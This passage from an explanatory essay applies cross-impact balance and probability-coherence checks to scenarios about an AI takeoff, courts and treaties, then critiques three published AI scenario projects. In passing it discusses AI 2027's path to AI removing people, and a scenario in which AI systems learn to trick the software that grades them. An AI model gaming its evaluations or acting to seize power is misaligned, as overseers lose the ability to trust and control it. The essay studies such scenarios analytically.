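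*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) explains why even a careful reader can seldom weigh all the assumptions at once without a formal method. Ten parameters can influence one another in 90 ways, about half of which usually matter. If each parameter has three possible states, there are about 59,000 configurations. The psychologist George Miller concluded in 1956 that people can reliably handle about seven interacting items at a time, and later research suggests that even seven is too many.

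### Scoring how states affect each other

Cross-impact balance still asks judges about pairs, but then adds up their answers across the whole configuration. For each pair, the judge scores how strongly one state directly promotes or hinders the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) through 0 (no influence) to +3 (strongly promotes). Each pair needs a score in each direction, because a decisive gap may do great harm to the courts while working courts do little to close the gap. The running example needs 114 scores in total.

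Each score should cover only direct influence. If a rater thinks a fast takeoff hurts the courts only by producing a decisive gap, the score for takeoff's effect on the courts should be 0, because the gap's effect on the courts is scored separately. Otherwise the same influence would be counted twice.

Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another parameter add up to zero. For example, judges might score the influence of a fast takeoff as +2 on a decisive gap, 0 on a large one and −2 on a narrow one. The method works without this rule, but following it helps judges remember that whatever promotes one state holds back the others.

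To test a configuration, the checker takes each parameter in turn and adds up the scores that its possible states receive from the rest of the configuration. This total is the state's impact score. In symbols, the impact score of state *l* of parameter *j* is

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l),

where zᵢ is the state that the configuration assumes for parameter *i*, Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the judge's score for the effect of that state on state *l*, and the sum runs over all parameters except *j*. The configuration is consistent if every assumed state scores at least as high as each alternative to it:

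θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every parameter *j* and every state *l*.

If an assumed state scores lower than the best alternative, the difference is that parameter's inconsistency. The inconsistency of the whole configuration is the largest of these differences. An assumed state that ties with the best alternative passes, though Weimer-Jehle calls a configuration with a tie only marginally consistent.

A method sheet from ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, compares a consistent configuration to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can do better by changing only their own move. Similarly, no parameter in a consistent configuration has another state that would score higher while the other parameters stayed the same.

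This is a stricter standard than coexistence, so a future that fails it might still occur, at least for a while.

The method can be too lenient, because enough positive scores can outweigh a −3 even when the −3 marks a logical contradiction. A checker therefore still needs a list of forbidden pairs, and the panel in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* produced one along with its scores.

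Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying every score that affects one parameter by the same positive number leaves the consistent configurations unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the influences on the same parameter matter. Two judges therefore get the same list if one uses proportionally larger numbers throughout, or scales up the influences on courts more than the influences on treaties.

### A worked example

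The following matrix uses made-up scores to show the arithmetic. It has four parameters with two states each, which makes 16 configurations. The gap is "decisive" if the leading company could overpower anyone without comparable AI. "Deal" means that the international cap from the running example is obeyed. Each number is the effect on the state at the top of the column, and the other state of that parameter gets the opposite score.

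| Source of the influence | Fast takeoff | Decisive gap | Law functions | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradual takeoff | | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Decisive gap | 0 | | −2 | −2 |
| Narrow gap | 0 | | +1 | +1 |
| Law functions | 0 | −1 | | +1 |
| Law fails | 0 | +1 | | −1 |
| Deal | −3 | −1 | +1 | |
| No deal | +1 | 0 | 0 | |

If the court story has no cap, its configuration in November 2028 is "fast, decisive, law functions, no deal". To check it, the reader picks out the four rows for those states and adds up each column.

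| Parameter | Assumed state | Sum for the assumed state | Score of the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | 0 + 0 + 1 = +1 | −1 | Supported |
| Gap | Decisive | 2 − 1 + 0 = +1 | −1 | Supported |
| Law | Functions | −1 − 2 + 0 = −3 | +3 | Falls short by 6 |
| Deal | No deal | 1 + 2 − 1 = +2 | −2 | Supported |

The configuration fails on the rule of law, with an inconsistency of 6, even though every pair of its assumptions could pass a pairwise check. The most negative single influence on the rule of law is −2, from the company's decisive lead over its government. That score roughly matches the earlier verdict that such a lead strains the rule of law. The configuration fails because the takeoff adds to that strain and nothing in the scenario offsets it.

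Only two of the 16 configurations pass:

| Parameter | Fast configuration | Gradual configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast (+1) | Gradual (+3) |
| Gap | Decisive (+3) | Narrow (+4) |
| Law | Fails (+3) | Functions (+3) |
| Deal | No deal (+4) | Deal (+2) |

In the fast configuration, the takeoff produces a decisive gap. The takeoff and the gap undermine the courts, and the takeoff, the gap and the weakened courts all make a deal less likely. In the gradual configuration, the deal slows the takeoff, which keeps the gap narrow, and the courts and the deal support each other.

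A checker should be suspicious if the analysis yields one good world and one bad world that are exact opposites. Weimer-Jehle proves that if opposite states always have equal and opposite effects, then the opposite of any consistent configuration is also consistent. The scores in this example nearly meet this condition. A judge who fills in one row and then flips the signs for the next will tend to produce such pairs whatever the subject. The remedy is to score each state separately. For example, a narrow gap may help the courts less than a decisive gap hurts them, as it does here.

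The inconsistency figure reflects only the worst failure. The scenario "Fast, decisive, law functions, deal" also has an inconsistency of 6, but three of its four states lack support. The checker should list every parameter that fails.

### Replacing the unsupported states

When a configuration fails the check, the checker can use a procedure called succession to find out what it would become. The checker replaces each unsupported state with the highest-scoring alternative, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the court story's configuration, only the state of the rule of law has to change, from "functions" to "fails". Every state then has support, and the result is the fast configuration.

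Reaching a consistent configuration often takes longer, because each repair can create another inconsistency. In the example of five people who influence one another's opinions, Weimer-Jehle starts from a configuration in which Tom's and Nancy's opinions don't fit the influences on them. Changing their opinions makes Max change his, which affects Ray, then Helen, then Tom again. The fifth round gives a consistent configuration. Succession can also repeat the same few configurations forever.

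Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for choosing what to replace. The usual one changes all unsupported states at once. Another changes only the most inconsistent parameter, and a third goes through the parameters in order, starting with those that react fastest. All the rules lead to the same set of consistent configurations, but the one reached from a given starting point may depend on the rule.

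In the worked example, "fast, narrow, law functions, no deal" has two assumptions that lack support, each by 2: the narrow gap and the absence of a deal. If the gap changes first, it becomes decisive, the courts fail, and the process ends in the fast configuration. If the deal comes first, it slows the takeoff, and the process ends in the gradual configuration. The obvious question for an author whose scenario starts there is whether governments can conclude a deal before one company pulls away.

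A result's weight is the number of starting configurations that lead to it. Weights can't be probabilities, because they depend on how the checker makes its changes, even when the scenario stays the same. When the checker changes all unsupported states at once and leaves ties alone, 11 of the 16 starting configurations lead to the fast configuration and five to the gradual one. When it changes one parameter at a time, in the order takeoff, gap, law, deal, eight lead to each. Counting them this way also treats all 16 as equally relevant, although the world can start from only one.

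### How much depends on one judgement

The scores, including the scores of 0, are rough opinions, so a checker needs to know how much the result depends on each one. In the worked example, changing any single score by one point leaves the same two configurations on the list.

Only three of the possible two-point changes alter the list, and all three concern influences on takeoff speed, which has the weakest support in the fast configuration. For instance, a judge might think the absence of a deal slightly hinders a fast takeoff, because rivals who keep secrets waste effort repeating each other's work. Changing that score from +1 to −1 removes the fast configuration and leaves only the gradual one.

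The result for the court story is harder to change. For the story to pass, someone would have to change the score for one of the influences on the courts by three points, such as by raising the effect of a decisive gap from −2 to +1. The configuration still fails, with an inconsistency of 4, if the checker sets the −1 from a fast takeoff to 0 to answer the objection that it double-counts the effect of the gap.

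"Fast, narrow, law functions, no deal" and "gradual, decisive, law fails, no deal" narrowly fail, each with an inconsistency of 2. Small inconsistencies may only reflect imprecise scores, so Weimer-Jehle's book uses significance thresholds that depend on the number of parameters. A checker who tolerated an inconsistency of 2 here would keep four configurations but still reject the court story's.

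Changing scores one at a time doesn't show what happens when several are slightly wrong at once. In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) draws every score at random from a range around the judge's estimate and repeats the analysis many times. The range is wider where the judge is less sure. The simulated panel mentioned earlier used a standard deviation of 0.2 points for its most confident scores and 1.5 for its least confident.

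If every score in the worked example has a standard deviation of one point, and we ignore the ends of the scale, the gradual configuration passes in about 80 percent of draws, the fast one in 65 percent, and the court story's configuration in 2 percent. These percentages measure how robust each verdict is to errors in the scores, not how likely each future is.

### A missing parameter

Random draws can't reveal a parameter missing from the matrix, even though one missing parameter can matter more than any single score. Ross leaves this problem aside.

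Suppose the checker adds a fifth parameter for whether the government has AI comparable to the company's. A government with comparable AI supports the rule of law by +3, and one without it has an effect of 0. Adding a government with comparable AI to the court story's configuration raises the score for functioning courts from −3 to 0. Failing courts also score 0, so the two tie and the configuration passes.

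The tie means only that these scores don't determine what happens to the courts. A scenario with a fast takeoff, a decisive gap, no deal and a government well equipped with AI passes whether the courts function or fail. The original rejection therefore depended on the government having no such AI, which was an unstated assumption of the four-parameter matrix.

With the fifth parameter there are 32 configurations, and five pass:

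| Government's AI | Takeoff | Gap | Law | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not comparable | Fast | Decisive | Fails | No |
| Not comparable | Gradual | Narrow | Functions | Yes |
| Comparable | Fast | Decisive | Functions | No |
| Comparable | Fast | Decisive | Fails | No |
| Comparable | Gradual | Narrow | Functions | Yes |

The list now shows that three assumptions conflict when combined: a company has a decisive gap, the law is enforced, and the government has no comparable AI. Any two of them appear together in at least one row, but no row contains all three. The checker could find this conflict without ruling out any pair or assessing any set of three.

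An author could abuse this by inventing a helpful parameter for every scenario that would otherwise fail. To prevent that, the new parameter needs support from the other assumptions too. The government AI parameter has no incoming influences so far, so either of its states passes automatically. But a fast takeoff might leave the government too little time to catch up, and a company with a decisive lead might hire the people the government needs. If each of these scores −1 for comparable government AI, that state gets −2 against +2 for the alternative. The scenario then fails with an inconsistency of 4, and its author has to explain how the government got comparable AI.

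### Influences that depend on a third assumption

Adding up scores works for pressures that accumulate. It can't represent an influence that changes direction depending on something else.

Suppose a parameter records only whether countries have *signed* a cap on AI development. If everyone obeys the cap, it helps keep the gap between the leader and the rest narrow. If one country runs a hidden project, the cap widens that country's lead, because only its rivals slow down. A sum can't represent both effects, because switching from "no cap" to "cap" always changes the score for a decisive gap by the same amount, with or without a hidden project. Averaging the two effects would give the wrong amount in both cases.

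The simplest solution is to combine the two parameters into one with the states "no cap", "cap that everyone obeys" and "cap with a hidden project". Each state can then have its own effect on the gap.

The checker can also add a parameter for a combination of conditions. Weimer-Jehle shows how to score one so that it is true only when two conditions both hold. Each condition contributes +1 if it holds and −2 if it doesn't, so the parameter scores +2 and comes out true when both hold, but scores −1 and comes out false when only one does. Here the new parameter would be "a cheat benefits from the cap", and the conditions would be a signed cap and a hidden project. The new parameter can then push towards a decisive gap.

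Weimer-Jehle uses this construction to prove that cross-impact balance can represent any problem with a finite number of states. This answers the objection that the method is inherently limited to pairs. In practice, however, the construction may require many extra parameters and states, and someone has to notice that they are needed.

Two other remedies don't change the list of parameters. The 2023 book by Weimer-Jehle uses a separate matrix for each state of the parameter that an influence depends on. The simulated panel wrote a rule that raised one score by a point whenever two particular states occurred together. A rule is convenient for one or two exceptions, but a reader who looks only at the matrix will miss it.

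Judges usually reveal these cases by answering "it depends". The checker should then ask what it depends on and record the answer instead of a 0.

### Adding time

The steps of succession show the order of changes but not how long they take. In the worked example, the court story's configuration turns into one where the law fails, and the story itself ends with a government that ignores its highest court. The scores don't show whether such a change takes two months or ten years. A scenario that fails the test may therefore accurately describe a short transition, such as the time a company still needs to build its robots, so the checker should ask how long the author expects the situation to last.

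One way to extend the method to several periods, dynamic cross-impact balance, begins with a matrix for the first period. If a result crosses a threshold, experts prepare a new matrix for the next period, so the possible sequences branch. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, objects that nobody knows in advance which thresholds the results will cross, so the experts may have to come back several times.

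Zhao proposes preparing the matrices for all periods at the start, finding the consistent configurations in each, and linking those with the highest weights into a chain. This requires fewer meetings, but Zhao calls the chain the most probable path, even though weights don't measure probability. Zhao also acknowledges that different succession rules can give different weights, and that a symmetrical matrix may produce a chain that jumps from an extremely good world to an extremely bad one. To fix this, Zhao suggests filtering the configurations or adjusting their weights by hand, which brings back much of the subjective choice the method was supposed to limit.

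Ross instead starts each period from the previous period's result, and can limit how many changes happen within a period. If the limit is reached before the configuration becomes consistent, the period ends there and the model records how inconsistent it is. In a trial run on the energy transition with one large shock, this happened in 43 percent of periods on average. This seems useful for AI scenarios, because a takeoff that lasts eight months could easily be too fast for courts and treaties that need years to adjust. The analyst can also switch to a different matrix partway through, for example once AI systems can replace soldiers and a decisive gap becomes more dangerous to the courts.

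All of this requires more judgements. If the scores differ from period to period, a three-period version of the running example needs 342 judgements instead of 114. ScenarioWizard, a free program maintained by ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* in Stuttgart, can do the calculations, but someone still has to supply the scores. Large matrices also become hard to search fully, even by computer. Schweizer and Kurniawan (2016), in *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors*, put the practical limit for a full search at a few dozen parameters and suggest splitting larger matrices into smaller, linked ones.

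Extra time periods can also make the results look more scientific than they are. Ross describes the dynamic version as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating its paths as policy-grade results. Economists can compare a model of adjustment with data on how economies have adjusted before. Nobody has such data for courts during an AI takeoff, so the timing in a takeoff model is one more assumption the checker has to write down.

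## Testing the probabilities attached to assumptions

Forecasters often attach probabilities to the assumptions in a scenario, and the numbers can contradict each other even when the assumptions don't. Suppose a forecaster gives these three figures for the same country on the same date:

- A company has a decisive capability gap over its own government: 60 percent.
- The rule of law functions: 70 percent.
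- The rule of law functions if the company has that gap: 30 percent.

The forecaster's three probabilities can't all be right, even though each sounds reasonable and the two assumptions can coexist under the running example's definitions. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the company has the gap in 60, and the courts function in 30 percent of those, or 18. The courts function in 70 futures altogether, so the other 52 would have to be among the 40 futures without a gap, which would make the probability of functioning courts in those futures 130 percent.

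Gordon gives the general limits. If P(A | B) is the probability of A when B happens, then

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A | B) ≤ P(A) / P(B),

and of course it can't be below 0 or above 1 either. Here A is a functioning rule of law and B is the gap, so the third figure has to be at least 50 percent.

The forecaster could raise the third figure to 50 percent, lower the probability of the rule of law to 58 percent, or lower the probability of the gap to 42 percent. Each of these minimal repairs implies that the courts are certain, or almost certain, to function when there is no gap, so a believable repair has to go further. A forecaster who keeps the gap at 60 percent and the third figure at 30 percent, and thinks the courts have a 90 percent chance of functioning without a gap, should give the rule of law 54 percent overall. Gordon leaves the choice to the people who made the estimates, since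 nobody else knows which estimate they hold least firmly.

The checker should find out what the 70 percent referred to before asking for a repair. Perhaps it was the chance that the courts function *as long as nobody gains a decisive gap*. In that case the overall chance that they function is 46 percent, and there is no contradiction.

The results of a pairwise check allow an even simpler test. If two states can't coexist, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent. A forecaster who accepts that an obeyed cap rules out a fast takeoff can't consistently give an obeyed cap a probability of 50 percent and a fast takeoff 60 percent.

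### Why experts' answers break the rules

The program that Gordon and Hayward wrote in 1968 needed an initial probability for every event. For every pair of events, it also needed an estimate of whether one would make the other more or less likely, how strongly, and how soon. In later versions, experts directly estimated the probability of one event if another occurred.

The 1968 program treated an event that didn't happen as having no effect on the others. This works only if each event's initial probability is its probability when none of the others happen. If a decisive gap lowers the courts' chances to 30 percent and its absence leaves them at 70, their overall probability must be between the two. Gordon reports that researchers in some later studies asked for probabilities that assumed no other events happened, while others asked for probabilities that took the rest of the future into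 account. An expert who isn't told which kind to give may well mix them.

People also tend to answer a question about probability as if it were about causes. Gordon's own example, a matrix about the chemical industry, shows the result. It gives a 25 percent chance that computers take over much of chemical research and a 20 percent chance that conventional research yields declining returns. The chance of declining returns falls to 5 percent if computers take over, and the chance that computers take over rises to 50 percent if returns decline. Both answers make sense as causal claims, and both are within Gordon's limits, but the first implies that the two events occur together in 1.25 percent of futures and the second implies 10 percent.

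The simulation hides such conflicts because counting how often each event occurs always produces plausible-looking percentages, whatever the inputs. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, questioned this practice and proposed replacing the simulation with limits on how often events could occur together.

Checking probabilities in pairs can miss an inconsistency. A forecaster might give each of three companies a 50 percent chance of being the sole leader in AI. Any two of those figures are compatible, but all three add up to 150 percent.

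### Fitting one set of probabilities

Assigning each configuration its own probability, with the total adding up to 100 percent, rules out every contradiction of this kind. Statisticians call this a joint distribution. Any other probability is then a sum of some of these numbers, or a ratio of two such sums, so no two can conflict. In the running example, the joint distribution would consist of 72 numbers, 18 of them zero because their configurations combine a fast takeoff with an obeyed cap.

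Nobody can estimate thousands of such numbers directly, so later methods derive them from simpler judgements. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes one way to prevent contradictions during the interview. A computer calculates the lowest and highest values that each new answer can take, given the earlier ones. Before giving the third figure, the forecaster in the example would have learned that it had to be at least 50 percent.

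Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, instead let the experts contradict themselves and look for the joint distribution that fits their answers best:

1. The experts give every state a baseline probability.
2. For pairs of states, they estimate a multiplier, which is how many times likelier one state becomes if the other occurs. In the court example it is 30/70, or about 0.43. The multiplier is the same in both directions, which halves the work and prevents the conflict in Gordon's chemical matrix. Experts can skip two parameters if neither tells them anything more about the other once they know the parameters already covered.
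3. The computer starts with the baseline probabilities of one parameter and adds a second. It chooses the conditional probabilities that bring the chance of each pair of states as close as possible to what the experts' answers imply, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. It must reproduce the baseline probabilities exactly, and no probability may be negative.
4. It multiplies these out to get a probability for every combination so far, then adds the next parameter in the same way until none are left.
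5. The experts look again at the multipliers that differ most from the fitted ones.

Applied to the court example, this procedure keeps the 60 and 70 percent figures and raises the third from 30 to 50 percent. It also makes the courts certain to function if there is no gap. The method always treats the baseline figures as fixed, even if the forecaster was surest of the 30 percent. A checker should therefore use the fitted numbers to start a discussion, which makes step 5 more important than its place at the end suggests.

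Roponen and Salo tried the method on scenarios for how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Eleven parameters with three states each gave 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop computed all their probabilities in 3.9 seconds. The experts' answers contained contradictions. According to one set, stable growth in the industry would raise the probability of some levels of printing costs and lower none, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

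Many distributions fit even perfectly coherent answers equally well, because eleven parameters of that size have at most 495 multipliers, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. The program picks one that spreads probability fairly evenly where the experts have said nothing. The order in which it adds the parameters can also affect the result.

Roponen and Salo also co-wrote *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, and they repeat its objection that methods such as cross-impact balance can't be used in a risk analysis because they don't assign probabilities to scenarios. They add that analysts may focus on a small set of scenarios too early. The earlier paper cites an example from Weimer-Jehle in which only 3 of 324 configurations pass the consistency check. An estimate of total risk would also have to include the risk from the other 321. The paper also constructs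 matrices in which no configuration passes.

### Many likely assumptions make an unlikely story

People can assign coherent probabilities and still be surprised by what they imply. Ten independent assumptions that are each 80 percent likely have only an 11 percent chance of all being true, but that chance seems much higher if the assumptions form a good story.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. Yet the average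 estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events together. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

A consistency check may make this worse. Checkers remove the inconsistencies that would have made a reader doubt the story, and when two assumptions fit together poorly, they often add an explanation that must also be true. Asking about frequencies, as in the 100 futures above, is a partial remedy. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that this wording can make many such errors disappear.

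### Marcus's objection to AI 2027

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the conjunction problem to the darker ending of *AI 2027*. He calls the story "a house of improbable longshots" and complains that it gives no probabilities for its steps. He then supposes that the story needs eight independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance. The chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, and Marcus concludes that being hit by an asteroid is far more likely.

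The usual reply is that a scenario is one illustrative path. Any equally detailed account of the next ten years, including one in which AI stalls, is also extremely improbable. Much of the detail doesn't affect the plot. *AI 2027* has 4 percent of people naming AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, but the plot would be the same if the figure were 7 percent. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the AI safety institute MIRI, predicts that the scenario will look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event that it left out will have happened.

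This reply answers the complaint that the exact story won't come true, but it doesn't show that the story's *outcome* is likely. That depends on the combined probability of all the paths that lead to the outcome. Marcus is right that a single path can't establish this probability. His calculation also counts only one path, so it can't show that people are safe from being replaced by AI.

The calculation also depends heavily on the steps being independent, which Marcus assumes "for simplicity". The steps in *AI 2027* are far from independent. AI that is very good at AI research makes better AI more likely, and better AI makes a robot army more likely. The right probability for each step is therefore its probability *given that the earlier steps have happened*. The table keeps Marcus's 5 percent for the first step and varies the rest.

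| Chance of each later step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 25.6 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 2,560 |
| 80% | about 1 in 95 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 |

Marcus could answer that some later steps, such as AI choosing to get rid of people, are unlikely even if the earlier ones have happened. He may be right, but he would need to give an argument for each step. Otherwise a critic could make any scenario look impossible by dividing it into enough steps.

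Dependence also changes the figure for the ten likely assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance of a fast takeoff, and each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding if the takeoff is fast and a 65 percent chance if it isn't. Each still has an 80 percent chance overall, but if the assumptions are otherwise independent, the chance that all ten hold rises from 11 percent to 31 percent. It would be 80 percent if the assumptions always held or failed together, and zero if at least one of them failed in every possible future.

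When two assumptions are in tension, the chance that both hold is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. In the court example, multiplying 60 percent by 70 percent gives a 42 percent chance of a decisive gap with working courts. The forecaster who settled on 60, 30 and 90 percent would put that chance at only 18 percent, because they give working courts a 30 percent chance if there is a decisive gap.

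### When to use probabilities

Planners have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, writes that practitioners who build scenarios by intuition have largely persuaded their successors to leave probabilities out, but that the debate is not settled. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, encourage developers to use cross-impact analysis on catastrophic risks, though they recommend ordinary scenario analysis more strongly.

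Probabilities are worth assigning when a decision depends on them, for example when a ministry has to divide its budget between AI and pandemics. They work best for broad outcomes that many paths could lead to. If a scenario comes with published probabilities, the checker should test them, because the arithmetic takes minutes and doesn't depend on any opinion about AI.

Checking only for consistency is better when the question is whether a scenario is coherent, or when experts would only be guessing at the probabilities. Roponen and Salo concede that computation can't remove the subjectivity of expert judgement or deal with a world whose underlying patterns change. An AI takeoff would be an extreme change of this kind, and nobody knows enough to give one version of it a probability as precise as 8.62 percent.

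Ranges are often a good compromise. A forecaster might say that the chance of a decisive gap is between 40 and 60 percent, and that if one occurs, the courts have a 20 to 40 percent chance of functioning. The chance of a decisive gap with failed courts is then between 24 and 48 percent. If the ministry would prepare for any risk above 10 percent, it doesn't need a more exact number.

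## What three AI scenario projects checked and missed

At least three projects have used morphological analysis to build scenarios about advanced AI. One drew on a survey of experts, one came from a think tank, and the UK government produced the third for its own departments. Each published its parameters and described how it shortened its list of configurations, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

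### Fifteen million configurations

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) wanted to give security analysts a framework for thinking through different AI futures. They chose 14 parameters, including AI capability, takeoff speed and the type of organisation that develops advanced AI first. Ten of the parameters have three states and four have four, which makes 15,116,544 configurations.

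Kilian and colleagues sent a survey to AI companies, universities, risk researchers and online forums because they thought the usual small group of judges was unsuitable for a subject on which experts disagree so widely. They received 79 responses on how likely each state was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Some respondents found the impact questions too speculative to answer with confidence.

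The survey asked about each state separately. Respondents were supposed to ignore how the states depend on each other, because the researchers planned to deal with that later. But when they came to score the pairs, they simply averaged the two ratings:

| Pair of states | Likelihood ratings | Average | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability, fast takeoff | 0.27 and 0.45 | 0.36 | No |
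| Slow takeoff, centralised diffusion | 0.33 and 0.38 | 0.355 | Yes |

In this study, "low capability" means that AI hardly improves on the systems of 2022. A "fast takeoff" means that it goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. The two contradict each other by definition. A slow takeoff is consistent with "centralised diffusion", where a single laboratory or government programme has the most advanced system, yet this pair has almost the same score as the contradictory one.

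An average can't reveal a conflict between two states, because it depends only on how people rated each state by itself. Replacing a slow takeoff with a fast one raises a pair's score by 0.06 whether the other state is low capability or human-level AI, although a fast takeoff contradicts only low capability. The average also isn't the probability that both states occur, which can't be higher than the lower of the two ratings. The ratings themselves weren't really probabilities either. Those for the four takeoff speeds add up to 1.88, and Kilian and colleagues told respondents to treat the survey as a ranking exercise.

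The study includes a step called cross-consistency assessment, but the only removals it describes are of duplicates, such as a state paired with itself. The researchers kept 1,120 pairs. The 46 states in their multiplication (the text says 47) form only 981 possible pairs across different parameters, but an appendix defines three more states for superintelligence, and counting these as a fifteenth parameter brings the total to 1,119. The researchers therefore probably removed few pairs, if any, for being inconsistent.

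They also calculated correlations between the ratings and found, for example, a strong negative correlation between a fast takeoff and advanced AI taking more than 40 years. Correlations do contain some information about pairs of states, but two incompatible states can have positively correlated ratings if some respondents rate every dramatic outcome highly.

A clustering program then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores, and the researchers developed four scenarios from the groups. This procedure doesn't ensure that the states in a group are consistent with each other. One scenario, "Shadow Intelligent Networks", describes AI of low capability but includes a state called "AI ecology", in which AI reaches human and superhuman ability in several fields. Perhaps each program is weak and only the network is powerful, but a judge checking the states for consistency would have asked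 about this.

Kilian and colleagues wanted to show the range of plausible futures, not to forecast one. They report that some participants objected to the overlapping parameters, and they warn that experts have a poor record of predicting AI. The study is now mostly of historical interest. Its respondents thought advanced AI would most likely arrive in 20 to 40 years, and AI has since improved so much that "low capability" is no longer possible, which by itself removes a quarter of the 15 million configurations.

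### Four exclusions from the Centre for Future Generations

CFG published its exclusions, which makes them much easier to check. It chose its nine yes/no parameters from 25 candidates, though its methodology lists only 22 of them. The nine parameters make 512 configurations. The team then looked for pairs and triples of states to discard as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers.

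In the table below, "automated AI research" means that AI could speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.

| Excluded combination | CFG's reason | Type of exclusion | Configurations removed by this exclusion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable way to align very capable AI, no automated AI research | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Relevance | 128 |
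| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no international agreement | The first two can't both be true without an agreement | Formal, but only under some definitions | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models, no large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more to policymakers | Relevance | 128 |
| US-China arms race, no automated AI research | Governments would not give AI such priority | Empirical | 128 |

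Together the four exclusions leave 210 configurations. The two that concern consistency would leave 336 by themselves, so the other two removed 126 configurations only because CFG found them less useful. CFG says it dropped harmless open-weight models for this reason, not because they were unlikely. That is a sensible way to choose a few stories for readers, but anyone who used the shorter list to test another author's scenario might reject that scenario only because CFG had found its configuration less useful.

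The first exclusion also has a side effect that CFG probably didn't want. It removes futures that have neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, so alignment has been solved in every remaining future without automated research. The published stories don't support this. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains their full text, and in one of them, "The Plateau", progress stalls while AI systems are still learning to trick the software that grades them. When a parameter stops mattering, merging its states is safer than deleting one of them.

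CFG's exclusion rule for open-weight models appears to contain a misprint. The explanation says the rule removes futures in which such models cause no large-scale misuse, but the formula printed beside it removes futures in which safeguards fail. In one of the published endings, "Decentralised Mayhem", people strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and hackers then use it against retailers, transport companies and local governments. The formula would have removed this ending, so CFG presumably followed its explanation.

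### A front-runner and a narrow lead

In CFG's table, a developer is a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The American lead is narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These two states contradict each other if the front-runner is American.

The explanation of the exclusion uses CFG's other definition, a lead of *at least* a year. Under that definition there is no conflict, because an American front-runner would always have a "narrow" lead over China.

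The table's definition doesn't justify the exclusion either, because the front-runner could be Chinese. If a Chinese developer is two years ahead of everyone, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of it. Both states are then true, with or without an international agreement.

CFG may have meant that the United States is ahead by less than a year. "No narrow US lead" would then cover both futures with a dominant Chinese developer and futures in which the United States is far ahead, which European policymakers would want to plan for separately. Three states would solve the problem: the United States is at least a year ahead, China is at least a year ahead, or the gap is less than a year.

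With those states, there could be both a clear front-runner and a small gap between the two countries only if the front-runner came from somewhere else. That front-runner could be an international consortium, which may be why CFG made an exception for futures with an agreement.

### An arms race without automated AI research

CFG counts something as an arms race only if the American and Chinese governments have each launched a very large project to beat the other to a decisive advantage, for example by investing more than $10 billion or nationalising companies. CFG thought this unlikely without automated AI research, because only the rapid gains from automating research would make AI a high enough priority for national security.

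That reason has not held up well. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that countries across the world increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative, and describes "'arms race' dynamics, as we see today". At the time, developers were using AI to speed up key parts of their research but had not automated all of it. In "Open Frontier", one of the report's scenarios for 2030, AI still can't do all AI research, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese blocs, and states launch frequent cyberattacks.

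It is less clear whether events have contradicted the exclusion itself. The Government Office for Science doesn't say whether both governments run projects that meet CFG's definition, or how much AI has sped up research. If the speed-up had already reached threefold, the present rivalry would not be a counterexample.

Still, it would have been better to label the combination "strained" than to exclude it, because governments have competed to build weapons that could not design their own successors, such as battleships before 1914 and missiles during the Cold War.

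The stories by Özcan and colleagues suggest a better explanation for why an arms race might not happen. In "The Plateau", talk of a race fades because defence analysts decide that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge. In "Big AI", AI speeds up research by only 50 percent, and China stops short of an all-out race partly because AI agents aren't yet decisive in war. In both stories, whether countries race depends on AI's military value. If AI became decisive in war before it could automate research, governments would have strong reason to race. But CFG had removed decisive strategic advantage from its parameters, so the table couldn't show this.

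### What outside experts added

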